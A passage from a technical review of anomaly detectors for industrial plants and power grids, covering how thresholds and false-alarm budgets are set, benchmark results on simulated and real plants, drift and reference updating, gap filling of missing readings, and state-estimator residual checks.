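A detector looks better than it is when researchers use known attacks to set its threshold. The effect is strongest when they try every threshold on the test data and report the best score.

The same problem affects other settings. In 2023, Hartung and colleagues divided the labelled Tennessee Eastman test data into five parts, tuned each method on one part, tested it on others and compared the methods by their best F1 scores. All 27 methods scored above 0.9, and eight of them, including the untrained network, got the same score to four decimal places, 0.9333. A program that flagged every sample would get exactly that score if seven samples in eight were abnormal, so these eight methods may have been flagging nearly everything. When most of the test data is abnormal, the threshold with the best F1 score can be one that keeps the alarm on all the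 time.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under a curve that covers all possible thresholds. This area is useful for comparing models, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would accept. Two detectors with the same area can perform very differently at the threshold the operator uses.

### What a false-alarm budget buys

A false-alarm budget is the false-positive rate that control-room staff decide in advance to accept. Blakely derives it from how often the detector makes a decision. At one decision every 30 seconds, a rate of 0.1% produces about 3 false alarms a day, which may be tolerable, depending on the site. A rate of 1% produces about 29 a day, or more than one an hour.

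Even 0.1% leaves most flags false, because real events are so rare. Write π for the share of samples that are abnormal, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a plant has one real event a year, lasting an hour, and the detector flags 90% of the samples taken during the event. The year contains 1,051,200 samples, of which 120 are abnormal.

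| False-positive rate | False flags a year | Real flags a year | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,051 | 108 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,511 | 108 | 1% |

For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one false flag every three or four days.

The operator's experience also depends on how the flags are spaced. The 108 real flags all occur within one hour, so they count as one event. If the false flags were scattered, the operator would get about a thousand false alarms for each real event at the lower rate. Requiring several flags in a row before raising an alarm would remove most isolated flags but delay real alarms slightly. It would help less with false flags that come in runs, as they tend to when a pump changes speed or a sensor sticks.

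This arithmetic is also why good scores on public data are a poor guide to false alarms in a plant. If the same detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, were tested on data in which 22% of samples are abnormal, as in the gas pipeline recording, about 96% of its flags would be correct and its F1 score would be 0.93. In the plant with one event a year, its F1 score would be 0.02, even though both rates are the same.

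### Thirty methods on a real distillation plant

Engineers have monitored real plants with statistical methods for decades, but large side-by-side comparisons of learned detectors on real chemical equipment are recent. In *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024) ran 22 neural methods on data from 17 sensors on a small distillation column at the Technical University of Munich, which ran on plain water for 30 days. Fourteen of the methods had F1 scores below 0.25. The ranking also differed greatly from the one on Tennessee Eastman. The best method on Tennessee Eastman came tenth on the column, the second best came 21st, and MTAD-GAT rose from 21st to first, with an F1 score of 0.91.

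The 2026 benchmark by Hartung and colleagues is larger and covers 26 neural methods and 4 classical ones. Its data come from the same plant running with water, a mixture of butanol and water, or a family of liquids called OME. The faults included clogging, overheating, failed instruments and operators' mistakes. Some occurred on their own, and the researchers induced others.

The last column of the table shows what a program would score under the ordinary F1 formula if it flagged every sample.

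| Data | Mean F1 of 30 methods | Best F1 | Abnormal share of test samples | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman | 0.859 | 0.911 | | |
| OME | 0.629 | 0.718 | 36% | 0.53 |
| Butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 41% | 0.58 |
| Water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 25% | 0.40 |

The comparison with flagging everything is rough, because Hartung and colleagues scored overlap between events and their formula penalises one long flag that covers several faults. Still, the average method on the real plant did not clearly beat a program that flags everything regardless of the data.

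Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to the plant more than to the models. Real faults such as clogging develop over 10 to 60 minutes, and early on they look like ordinary variation. The control system also hides them. If a heater loses power, for example, the controller opens the steam valve further and the temperature stays where it should be. The fault then appears in the valve position, so a detector that monitors only temperatures will miss it. The training recordings also contained 4% to 24% abnormal samples, which may have lowered the scores further.

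The way a detector is tested can affect its score as much as the plant it is tested on. MTAD-GAT scored 0.91 on water runs in a 2024 study and 0.48 in a 2026 study, although both sets of data came from the same plant. The later study used more data and a different scoring method, so a single published score is weak evidence of how a detector would perform elsewhere.

The benchmark results are also mixed on whether neural networks outperform classical methods. Hartung and colleagues conclude that they do, because the best neural method had a higher F1 score than the best classical one for all three materials. But the best neural method for OME was not the best for the other two materials, and an operator would have to pick one in advance. Averaged over the three materials, the best single neural method scored 0.590 and the best classical one 0.562. In the supporting data, the classical methods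 ranked first as a group on the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct over all thresholds.

All of this comes from one small pilot plant. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published a wider collection that includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, although they could not share every detail of that process.

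### The same disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

In Hartung and colleagues' comparison, the simulator and the real plant had different faults, so the lower scores could come from either the plant or the faults. Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, applied the same disturbances to a simulator and a real plant. The simulator, Tennessee Eastman, had 53 channels of data. The real plant, a test loop that uses liquid sodium to carry heat, had 143.

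Blakely took recordings of normal operation, altered some of the readings or commands as an attacker might, and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered recordings flagged the result. The nine types of disturbance were based on a hazard analysis of the sodium plant. Two needed equipment the simulated plant lacks.

The size of a disturbance depended on the channel. If a channel's permitted range starts at ℓ and has width S, Blakely drew each level as

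x = ℓ + S b

where b is a random fraction from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. In the mildest of four tiers, b varies only as much as the channel normally does. In the second, its standard deviation is one sixth of the range. For one simulator channel, this raises the spread from about 5% of the range to 17%. The third tier pushes values towards the limits, and the fourth can exceed them. Blakely reports mainly the second tier, where values are often unusual but stay within limits, so a fixed limit alarm has nothing to react to.

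The tests covered eleven detectors, with the same settings on both plants. The four classical ones were Hotelling's T-squared, PCA reconstruction, an isolation forest and a change-point detector, which looks for sudden changes in how a signal moves. The two neural ones were an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster. The other five learned statistical dependencies or causal links between channels. The table shows the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each of two families flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

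| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Linked channels shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
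| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several thermocouples moved together | | 100% | | 12% |
| Sensors pinned to a fixed value | | 100% | | 10% |

The neural detectors lost most of their ability on the real plant. The best classical results held up except on the flow oscillation, where detection fell from 100% to 6%. Each of these results comes from the best of four detectors, which can differ from row to row, so an operator would have to run all four to match the whole classical column. With each detector making one decision every 30 seconds, the four could raise up to about 12 false alarms a day, instead of 3 for a single detector. Performance dropped most for the detectors based on statistical dependencies. They flagged at least 84% of samples in five of the simulator's seven disturbances, but on the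 real plant they flagged 2% or less in every case except the loss of sensor precision.

None of the detectors tested, including those outside the table's two families, caught replayed data on either plant. In a replay attack, the attacker records readings while the plant is healthy and later sends them to the control room in place of live ones. The recorded readings are genuine, with the usual noise and correlations, so they fit the detector's reference for normal operation. In a plant that runs steadily, last week's readings look much like today's. Catching a replay would require an outside check, such as making a small deliberate change to the plant and seeing whether it appears in the readings.

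The change-point detector had two further gaps that follow from its formula. It scores how much a reading changes from one sample to the next, how much that change varies, and how widely recent readings scatter. If an attacker adds 0.50 to sensor readings of 3.00, 3.02 and 2.99, they become 3.50, 3.52 and 3.49, but the changes between them and their scatter stay the same. Blakely measured how often a disturbed sample scored higher than a normal one, where 50% is chance. For constant offsets on the real plant, the figure was 50.0% at all four tiers.

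On sensors pinned to a fixed value, the change-point detector did worse than chance, at about 44%. A pinned sensor has no noise, so by this detector's measure it appears steadier than a working one. PCA reconstruction, which compares levels, separated the pinned sensors from normal data perfectly. The change-point detector was perfect on four other disturbances. A plant that keeps only a few detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things, even if one of them has a lower average score.

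### How far the rankings carry over

Blakely's results give some support to the idea that the best detector on a simulator will also be the best in a real plant, even if detection rates are lower there. At the 0.1% budget, Kendall's rank correlation between the detector rankings in the two plants was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors swapped places.

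The evidence for this is weak. Blakely claims a positive association but does not claim that it is statistically significant, because the result depends on how the tiers and disturbances are combined. The ordering also changed more between two disturbances on the same plant than between the two plants. That may explain why Muraleedharan and colleagues found such large changes, since the faults in their comparison changed along with the plant. For someone choosing a detector, this suggests that the kinds of fault in a test matter at least as much as whether the test plant is real.

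Blakely disagrees with Hartung and colleagues about whether neural or classical methods do better on real data, and the design of their tests could account for much of the disagreement. Hartung and colleagues gave each method up to 24 hours to find good settings. Blakely set almost all the neural networks' settings once and never tuned them, which keeps the comparison uniform but probably hurts the networks more than it hurts PCA. The number of candidates also matters, and the family with more of them won in both studies. Hartung and colleagues compared the best of 26 neural methods with the best of 4 classical ones, while Blakely compared the best of 4 classical detectors with the best of 2 neural ones.

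Detectors with the same false-positive rate can also raise different numbers of alarms. Blakely's LSTM produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would raise roughly one false alarm a week. If three a day were allowed, it could run at a false-positive rate of about 2% and would probably detect more anomalies.

Blakely's results have several other limits. One plant is a simulated chemical works and the other a real sodium loop, so either simulation or the type of process could have caused the difference. The test periods fell within the training period, so the models had already trained on the unaltered version of each recording, and Blakely did not measure how much this helped or hurt each family. The disturbances were added to old recordings, so no controller responded to them, and none of the simulated attackers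 adapted to the detector. The paper is a preprint. An AI model, Claude, wrote its analysis software, and Blakely reviewed the output.

The largest gap in the test data is in operating conditions. Of 2,796 labelled segments in the sodium plant's record, 96.4% were steady state and 3.4% were transient, with no startups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns from their data before testing. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in a plant that often changes operating conditions, because a network could learn several kinds of normal behaviour and a fixed statistical model could not. Neither study has the data to test this.

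## When normal operation changes

A detector's normal reference describes how the plant ran during training, but the plant keeps changing. Pumps wear, cold winter water needs more pressure to pass through the same filters, and engineers change setpoints, the values that controllers try to hold. A maintenance crew may replace a valve with one that closes more slowly. Lasting changes in normal behaviour are called drift. Plants also switch between operating regimes, such as steady state, startup and shutdown. In an emergency, staff may run the plant in a way nobody has tried before. None of these changes is a fault, but a detector trained only on the earlier behaviour may flag them all.

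Such changes can appear within days. Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa (2021), in *DAICS*, found several in the eleven-day SWaT recording. One water-quality sensor read between 153 and 236 millivolts during the training week, but its normal range over the next four days was 141 to 328. A backup pump that had stayed in one state throughout training later entered a second state that was also normal. Backup pumps are a particular problem because they start only when the main pump stops. If that never happened during training, the detector will flag the backup pump when it starts as intended. In WADI, the water distribution testbed, the highest normal reading of one flow sensor rose from 2.3 to 3.3 cubic metres an hour. Neither dataset's documentation explains these changes.

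Conditions outside the process also affect detection. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) compared simple statistical methods with an autoencoder on a model of manufacturing in an autoclave, a heated pressure vessel. The simple methods performed very well and did not need many examples of attacks, but fluctuating environmental conditions remained a significant challenge. For a plant like this, variation in the surroundings may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

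### What a small shift does to a threshold

Suppose a detector's score on normal data follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If normal operation changes so that the mean score rises by δ while the threshold stays put, the rate becomes

f(δ) = 1 − Φ(2.33 − δ)

where Φ(x) is the share of the original bell curve that lies below x. After a shift of two standard deviations, the threshold is only 0.33 above the new mean, and 37% of normal samples exceed it. The last column below assumes one decision every 30 seconds.

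| Shift in standard deviations | False-positive rate | Normal samples flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 98 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 266 |
| 2 | 37% | 1,072 |
| 3 | 75% | 2,159 |

A stricter threshold does not prevent this increase in false alarms. If the threshold is set to flag 0.1% of normal readings, the same shift of two standard deviations raises false alarms from about 3 a day to about 400.

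Scores can also shift downward, for example if the plant runs more steadily than it did during training. This is harder to notice because the detector raises fewer alarms. Suppose a fault adds 3 to the score. With the original threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 75% of the faulty samples. If the mean score on normal data then falls by 2, the detector flags only 9%. False alarms also almost stop, so staff could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

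Detectors that combine many sensors can be even more sensitive, because the squared distance adds up the shifts of all of them. If 51 uncorrelated sensors each drift by one standard deviation, a typical normal sample's squared distance rises from about 51 to about 102, above the 99% threshold of about 77. More than nine in ten normal samples would then raise an alarm, although no single sensor's reading would look unusual.

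### Five detectors on three testbeds

Shi and colleagues used the residuals of five detectors to measure how far normal behaviour had moved in recordings from SWaT, WADI and HAI. GDN and FuSAGNet learn a graph of the sensors. TranAD rebuilds the readings with a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. NSIBF combines a learned model of the process with a statistical filter, and GeCo derives its own process models. For each detector, they calculated a normal reference from the training data and set a threshold that 1% of the training samples exceeded. They then applied the threshold to the normal samples in the later test recording.

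On SWaT, that threshold flagged 79.6% of normal samples for GDN, 79.2% for FuSAGNet, 78.3% for TranAD and 80.3% for NSIBF, but 1.3% for GeCo. Shi and colleagues used the squared distance for all five, so the figures do not measure how often each detector would raise alarms with its own scoring rule.

They also do not identify the physical cause. Residuals tend to be smaller on the data a model was trained on than on new data, even if the plant has not changed. This probably accounts for some of the excess but is unlikely to account for most of it, because the same procedure on HAI produced scores on normal test data close to those in training. Some SWaT samples labelled as normal may also have been recorded while the plant was recovering from earlier staged attacks.

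A detector that flags 80% of normal samples is useless as an alarm, but its scores may still help distinguish attacks from normal operation. Shi and colleagues checked this with the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On SWaT, GDN had an AUC of 0.814, FuSAGNet 0.848 and NSIBF 0.836, so their attack samples still tended to score higher than normal ones, even though nearly all samples scored above the old threshold. TranAD had an AUC of 0.428, which is worse than guessing.

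### Deciding when to update the reference

An operator cannot calculate an AUC without labelled attacks, so Shi and colleagues also designed a screening statistic that needs no labels. It uses the energy e, which is half the squared distance. If the detector has p residuals and the reference is correct, the average energy of normal samples is p/2. The statistic divides the recording into blocks of one hour and compares typical energy with that value:

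D = median over all blocks of [(median e within the block) / (p/2)]

Brief spikes barely affect the inner median, and a few unusual hours barely affect the outer one. A value near 1 means that the plant still behaves roughly as it did in the training data. The five detectors scored between 0.18 and 1.02 on HAI. On SWaT, GeCo scored 0.18 and the other four scored between 62.5 and 8,710. On WADI, three detectors scored above 20 million. Shi and colleagues trace GDN's score to a sudden step in the energy of normal samples.

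Their rule was to keep the old reference if D was below 3 and consider an update if D was above 10. They chose these limits using GDN on the three testbeds and then applied them to the other twelve combinations of detector and testbed. No combination fell between the limits, so the experiment does not show what to do with a borderline value.

The software updated the reference every hour by recalculating the mean and covariance from a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. The detector's model stayed the same. The software skipped an update when the detector had been raising many alarms, in case an attack was under way. The table shows the mean AUC when the software never updated the reference, always updated it, or updated it only where D was above 10.

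| Policy | All 15 combinations | The 12 not used to set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update selectively | 0.809 | 0.805 |

Always updating gained almost nothing on average because large gains and losses cancelled out. In all eight combinations where D was low, updating reduced the AUC, in one case from 0.887 to 0.518. Of the seven where D was high, four improved and three stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

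About 97% of selective updating's total net gain over never updating came from GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD on one testbed, WADI, where they gained 0.335, 0.316 and 0.204. The result is good evidence that updating helps after a large step change like the one in WADI, but weaker evidence that it helps with gradual drift. Shi and colleagues also calculated D from complete recordings, which a control room would not have when deciding whether to update.

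The rule did not carry over reliably to batch production, in which a plant makes one load at a time instead of running continuously. Shi and colleagues tried it on recordings in the NoBOOM collection from a small batch distillation plant, using five-minute blocks and a ten-minute reference window. In the 17 recordings where D was above 10, updating improved the AUC in five, worsened it in eight and changed it little in four. Conditions change over the course of a batch, so the last ten minutes may be a poor guide to the next ten, although the test cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

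### The updating dilemma

Updating the reference keeps it from becoming outdated, but can also cause a fault to be treated as normal operation. If a failing sensor drifts by a tenth of a standard deviation every hour, it passes a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations from a fixed reference after about a day. If the software instead recalculates the reference every hour from the same 12-hour window as before, the window's average lags the present by seven to eight hours, so the sensor always appears to be only 0.7 or 0.8 standard deviations off. After ten days, the sensor is wrong by 24 standard deviations, but the drift still doesn't trigger the detector.

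A long attack can have a similar effect. One attack in the SWaT recording lasted about ten hours and made up about 70% of the attack samples that Shi and colleagues scored. With a 12-hour window, much of the reference soon consisted of the attack itself. Hourly updates without any safeguard made the four detectors with outdated references worse at finding the long attack, though better at finding the shorter ones. The updates lowered these detectors' AUC by between 0.013 and 0.139 overall, but raised it by between 0.125 and 0.328 when Shi and colleagues left the long attack out of the scoring.

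With longer windows, the detector would absorb faults into its reference more slowly, but the reference would also stay outdated for longer after a legitimate change. It may not be possible to tell a fault from a legitimate change using the data alone, since a worn pump and a slowly closing valve can produce the same readings. Retraining also gives an attacker a way to influence the detector. Ozbek and colleagues note that attack samples in the training data can weaken the boundary between normal and abnormal.

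### Guarded updates and moving thresholds

Shi and colleagues partly addressed this dilemma with a safeguard that skipped an update if more than 20% of the previous hour's samples had exceeded a threshold based on recent data. For FuSAGNet on SWaT, the AUC was 0.848 with a fixed reference, 0.709 with unguarded updates and 0.920 with guarded ones. The safeguard also restored most of the performance that GDN had lost with unguarded updates, but it did not improve TranAD or GeCo.

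The guard's design leaves gaps. The slowly failing sensor would never raise enough alarms to trigger it. A legitimate change of regime could trigger it at once and delay the update the detector needs. The software also resumes updating after 24 skipped updates in a row, so data from an attack that lasts more than a day can still enter the reference.

A detector can also keep the reference fixed and update only the threshold. Shi and colleagues tested a threshold set so that 1% of samples in a recent 12-hour window exceeded it. The table compares this threshold with the original one and with guarded updates on SWaT. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

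| Detector | Fixed reference and threshold | Fixed reference, moving threshold | Guarded updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 16.4% / 10.4% | 35.1% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 19.5% / 2.0% | 71.2% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 71.1% / 3.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 16.2% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

The best option differs by detector. NSIBF did best with a moving threshold, FuSAGNet with guarded updates and GeCo with no changes. Each of these combinations reached a detection rate of about 70%, while the wrong option could reduce it to 5%. An operator would struggle to choose an option without recorded attacks to test on. The long attack dominates these figures, so a detection rate of 70% could mean that a detector caught that attack and little else.

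Abdelaty and colleagues designed a threshold that adjusts to the detector's recent errors. A small neural network predicts the next errors from past ones, and the software adds the largest prediction to a fixed base. The base is the mean plus one standard deviation of the errors on held-out normal data. This suits a plant where electrical interference makes every sensor noisier for a few hours. But if a fault gradually increases the errors, the threshold will probably rise with them.

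### Asking a person to confirm the change

The DAICS detector updates its model only when a technician confirms that an alarm was false. The technician needs to understand the plant but not the algorithm. If the alarm came from an unfamiliar combination of pump and valve states, the software adds that combination to its list of normal ones, which had 146 entries for SWaT and 2,001 for WADI. If it came from a group of sensors, the software retrains the part of the network that predicts their readings, which took about 0.4 seconds.

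The technician's review adds information that the sensor data lack, such as that a crew replaced a valve that morning. But it depends on the technician being right and having time to check. After a large shift, the technician might face hundreds of flags a day, and each one dismissed in haste could train the detector to ignore a real fault. The technician also never sees a slow fault that raises no alarm.

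*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on machine learning in general, proposes a rule for such cases. If the software detects drift but has too few labelled examples to retrain safely, it alerts the staff and monitors the model more closely. It retrains later if enough labels arrive while the signs of drift persist. Labels are scarce in most plants, so a detector following this rule would probably alert staff far more often than it retrained. That is safer than automatic retraining, but the staff have to investigate the alerts.

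### Separate models and physical rules

If a plant has a few known regimes, engineers can train a model for each and switch between them, often using the control system's existing record of which regime is active. This avoids treating a planned change as drift. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends scheduling retraining when someone changes a process parameter, provided the system monitors those parameters. When the software detects an unplanned change of regime, it should suspend anomaly decisions until it has retrained on the new conditions. This prevents a run of false alarms but leaves the plant without the detector during the change. If the software mistook a fault for a change of regime, it could suspend detection and then retrain on data from the fault.

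Separate models do not remove drift within a regime either. In the batch distillation test, Shi and colleagues trained a separate detector for each operating point, and D was still above 10 in 17 of the 24 recordings they could evaluate.

Rules from physics should hold up better, since many of them do not depend on the season or the setpoint. For example, the rule that predicts a tank's level from its inflow and outflow holds whether the operator keeps the tank at two metres or four. Of the five detectors, GeCo comes closest to using such rules, and it was the only one whose false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 1% on SWaT. However, a stable false-positive rate did not guarantee good detection. On WADI, GeCo's D was very low, but its AUC was only 0.675, compared with 0.886 for NSIBF.

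Physical rules can also become outdated when someone changes the equipment. If someone connects a second tank with the same area to the first, the same inflow raises the level half as fast, and the old rule reports a leak that does not exist. An engineer who is told about the new tank can correct the tank area in the rule in a minute, whereas a neural network would need new training data.

### The same plant in later years

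Most research on SWaT uses the 2015 recording, although *DKD-KAN* (2026) also lists versions from 2017, 2019 and 2020. With the later versions, researchers can test a detector on data from the same plant recorded years after its training data.

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained a sensor-graph detector on the 2015 data and ran it on recordings from 2017 and 2019. To limit the effect of gradual drift, they set the threshold on sudden rises in the score instead of its level. If sₜ is the score at time t, the detector raises an alarm when

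max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁) ≥ q

where q is a value that only 0.1% of the rises in a normal calibration period exceeded. With a sample every 10 seconds, this should produce about one false alarm every three hours. On the 2015 attacks the detector kept to that rate, and it caught 20 of the 36 attacks that physically affected the plant.

On normal data from 2017, the false-positive rate was roughly ten times higher, or three or four false alarms an hour. Many came from the same few sensors. The rule had not protected the detector against two years of change. A threshold on sudden rises is also poorly suited to catching slow faults.

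Koistinen and colleagues then tried two remedies. They recalculated the threshold from the 2017 data and, separately, trained a new model on those data. When tested on the 2019 recordings, both remedies brought the false-positive rate back to its intended level, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have concluded that the problem was solved. But neither detected the 2019 attacks effectively.

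Koistinen and colleagues attribute the new threshold's failure to a change in how the plant worked, such as a different configuration, rather than just a shift in its readings. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. The model trained on 2017 data also failed, so changes between 2015 and 2017 cannot be the whole explanation. The plant may have changed again by 2019, or the later attacks may have been harder to detect. The 2019 sensor data contain only 11 attacks in two four-hour recordings, too few to decide between these explanations.

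Evidence for 2020 is more limited. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) generated 117,960 rules meant to describe attacks on SWaT, then searched for the same patterns in normal operation. It found 2.56% of them in the 2015 data, 2.09% in the 2019 data and 1.44% in the 2020 data. This decline does not show how much the plant changed because, as the paper notes, it may reflect the different sizes of the datasets.

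### Startup, shutdown and emergencies

All of the remedies above need data from the new conditions, and for some conditions hardly any data exist. The real-plant benchmarks in the previous section contain no startups or shutdowns, and testbed recordings such as SWaT consist mainly of routine operation and staged attacks. Published results therefore give almost no indication of how often a detector would raise false alarms during a startup, or whether it would detect a fault that occurred during one.

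Collecting more startup data would be slow. Suppose a plant starts up twice a year, each startup lasts two hours, and the detector takes a sample every 30 seconds. That yields 480 startup samples a year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only one sample in 1,000 should exceed the threshold, so it would take about two years to collect one such sample and about twenty to collect ten. By then the plant would have drifted. Samples within one startup also resemble each other closely, so the 960 samples from the first two years would amount to only four independent examples.

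Even routine operation can provide too little data for a strict threshold. Koistinen and colleagues could not reliably set a false-positive rate below 0.1% with their six days of normal data. According to earlier work they cite, even one false alarm every six months may be too many for an industrial site. At one sample every 10 seconds, that is less than one false alarm per million samples.

Emergencies are harder to prepare for than startups because no two are alike. A plant that has lost its main power supply may run on half its pumps, with some controllers in manual and the valves in a combination of positions not seen before. Engineers could simulate such conditions and train detectors on the results, but most of the detectors Blakely tested on both a simulator and a real plant did far worse on the real one. Without suitable training data, a detector is likely to flag most of what the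 staff do to keep the plant safe, so its flags would no longer help them tell a new fault from the effects of their own actions.

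## When sensor readings or training data are wrong

Even if a plant has not changed since training, ordinary faults can corrupt the readings its detector depends on. In the storage tank example, the pump raises the level by 12 centimetres a minute. If the network drops packets, the SCADA server gets no level reading for a few seconds, and if the link fails, it gets no telemetry at all. A frozen sensor keeps sending 3.00 metres. Staff could spot this while the pump is running because the level should be rising, but when the tank is idle, a working sensor would also read about 3.00.

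A miscalibrated level sensor whose current is 0.4 milliamperes too high overstates the level by 12.5 centimetres. If the fault was already present during training, the detector learns the wrong level as normal and may flag the change when a technician corrects the sensor. Clock errors attach correct values to the wrong times. If the flow meter stamps its readings a minute late, the level seems to rise by 12 centimetres before any water flows in.

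SCADA's quality marks are meant to warn of such faults, but the marks can also be wrong. NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018) describes invalid data from neighbouring grids that was marked as good. Maintenance on a remote terminal unit was one possible cause, but often the neighbour's network had changed. Staff had to phone the neighbouring control room to find out the cause.

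### Filling the gaps

Many detectors need a complete set of readings, so software fills in the missing ones. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), a study of sensors in fusion research, compares three simple methods. Zero-fill replaces a missing reading with zero, mean-fill uses the sensor's average from the training data, and forward-fill repeats the last valid reading. Most industrial sensor systems behave like forward-fill, according to the study.

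Suppose the link to the tank fails for ten minutes when the level is 3.00 metres and the pump is running. The PLC stops the pump at 4.00 metres as usual. Forward-fill, which repeats the last reading, would show the level staying at 3.00 for ten minutes and then jumping to 4.00 in a single sample. A detector could flag both the flat line and the jump, even though nothing is wrong with the tank. Zero-fill would show an empty tank for those ten minutes.

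The same method can hide a real event. If the PLC fails to stop the pump, the water passes the 4.5-metre alarm limit 12.5 minutes into a 15-minute outage, but the screen still shows 3.00 metres. The alarm sounds only when the link returns, with the water at 4.80 metres. Mean-fill would also hide the rise. Drawing a straight line between the readings before and after the gap would be more accurate, but the software cannot do that until the outage ends.

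Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Just Impute, Detect* that more elaborate gap-filling models can also hide real faults or suggest false ones. Developers usually train these models on normal data to keep the average error small, so the models fill any gap with the most likely normal pattern. If a fault overlaps the gap, the filled values make the recorded part of the fault look more normal. Even without a fault, the join between real and filled values can look like a sudden change.

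Park and colleagues tested how gap-filling models affect anomaly detection on data from a computer server, with 40% of each window missing. With one model, the detector found 82% of the abnormal samples, but only 33% of its flags were correct, and its F1 score was lower than with no gap-filling model. Two other models improved the score substantially. A fourth, which they trained to preserve the detector's response to anomalies, raised it by 0.338.

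That gain depended on having other sensors to infer the missing values from. It was 0.356 in a test with all 38 channels. With only one channel it was 0.041, which was too small to distinguish from chance. On two sets of spacecraft data, where only one channel was an analogue sensor, the new model made detection slightly worse. A pumping station with one level sensor and one flow meter would probably gain little from such a model.

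A good detection score also does not mean that the filled values are accurate. When Park and colleagues cut the model's computing steps from 50 to 2, its error on readings that had never been missing rose from 1.86 to 63, but the F1 score hardly changed. Those values could badly mislead an operator who saw them on a trend display. *TSGuard* (2026), a system for environmental sensors, reduces this risk by checking each filled value against physical limits and showing the operator how it reached the value.

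### How a state estimator checks its meters

A grid's state estimator can catch many faulty readings because the grid has more meters than it strictly needs. If m meters measure n unknown quantities, m − n of them are spare. The estimator finds the grid condition that best fits the readings and calculates J, the sum of squared residuals with each divided by the meter's typical error. If the meters are healthy and their errors follow a bell curve, J roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so the program raises an alarm when

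J > χ²₁₋α(m − n)

where α is the accepted false-alarm probability.

In the example from the first section, two meters on the same line read 100 and 106 megawatts, with typical errors of 1 and 2. The estimate was 101.2, which gives J = 1.2² / 1² + 4.8² / 2² = 7.2. This exceeds 6.63, the 99% limit with one spare meter, so the check raises an alarm.

A second test is used to identify the faulty meter. It divides each residual by its expected spread and compares the largest result with a threshold, which *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) sets by the three-sigma rule. Here both results are 2.68, below the threshold of 3. Even if they had exceeded it, equal results would not show which meter is faulty, and identifying it would require a third meter.

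### Errors that agree with one another

Suppose three meters, each with a typical error of 1 megawatt, measure a line that really carries 100.

| Readings in megawatts | J (99% limit 9.21) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 110 | 66.7 | The program drops the faulty meter and estimates 100 |
| 100, 110, 110 | 66.7 | The program drops the healthy meter and estimates 110 |
| 110, 110, 110 | 0 | No alarm, and the program estimates 110 |

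The case in the last row could happen without an attacker if all three meters took their signal from one miscalibrated transformer. The perfect fit looks suspicious, but the check has no lower limit. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains that the test ignores low values because bad data are assumed to increase the residual. The check also can't detect an error in a meter with no spare, because the estimator can always match that meter's reading exactly.

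*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) describes the residual as the distance between the sensor readings and the nearest set of readings that the laws of circuits allow. False readings that describe a possible condition of the grid therefore produce no larger a residual than genuine ones.

A missing reading can do less harm than a false one. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) points out that missing data removes a constraint from the calculation, while a remote terminal unit that records a false zero adds a wrong constraint. In the study's tests of a learned estimator, false zeros did more damage on large grids than on small and medium ones.

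### Errors that agree with a wrong map

If a remote terminal unit freezes and a line then trips, the control room may still receive the old breaker position and power flow. These false readings agree with each other and with an outdated network map that shows the line in service. Live meters elsewhere may reveal the conflict, but where there are few of them, the residuals could stay small.

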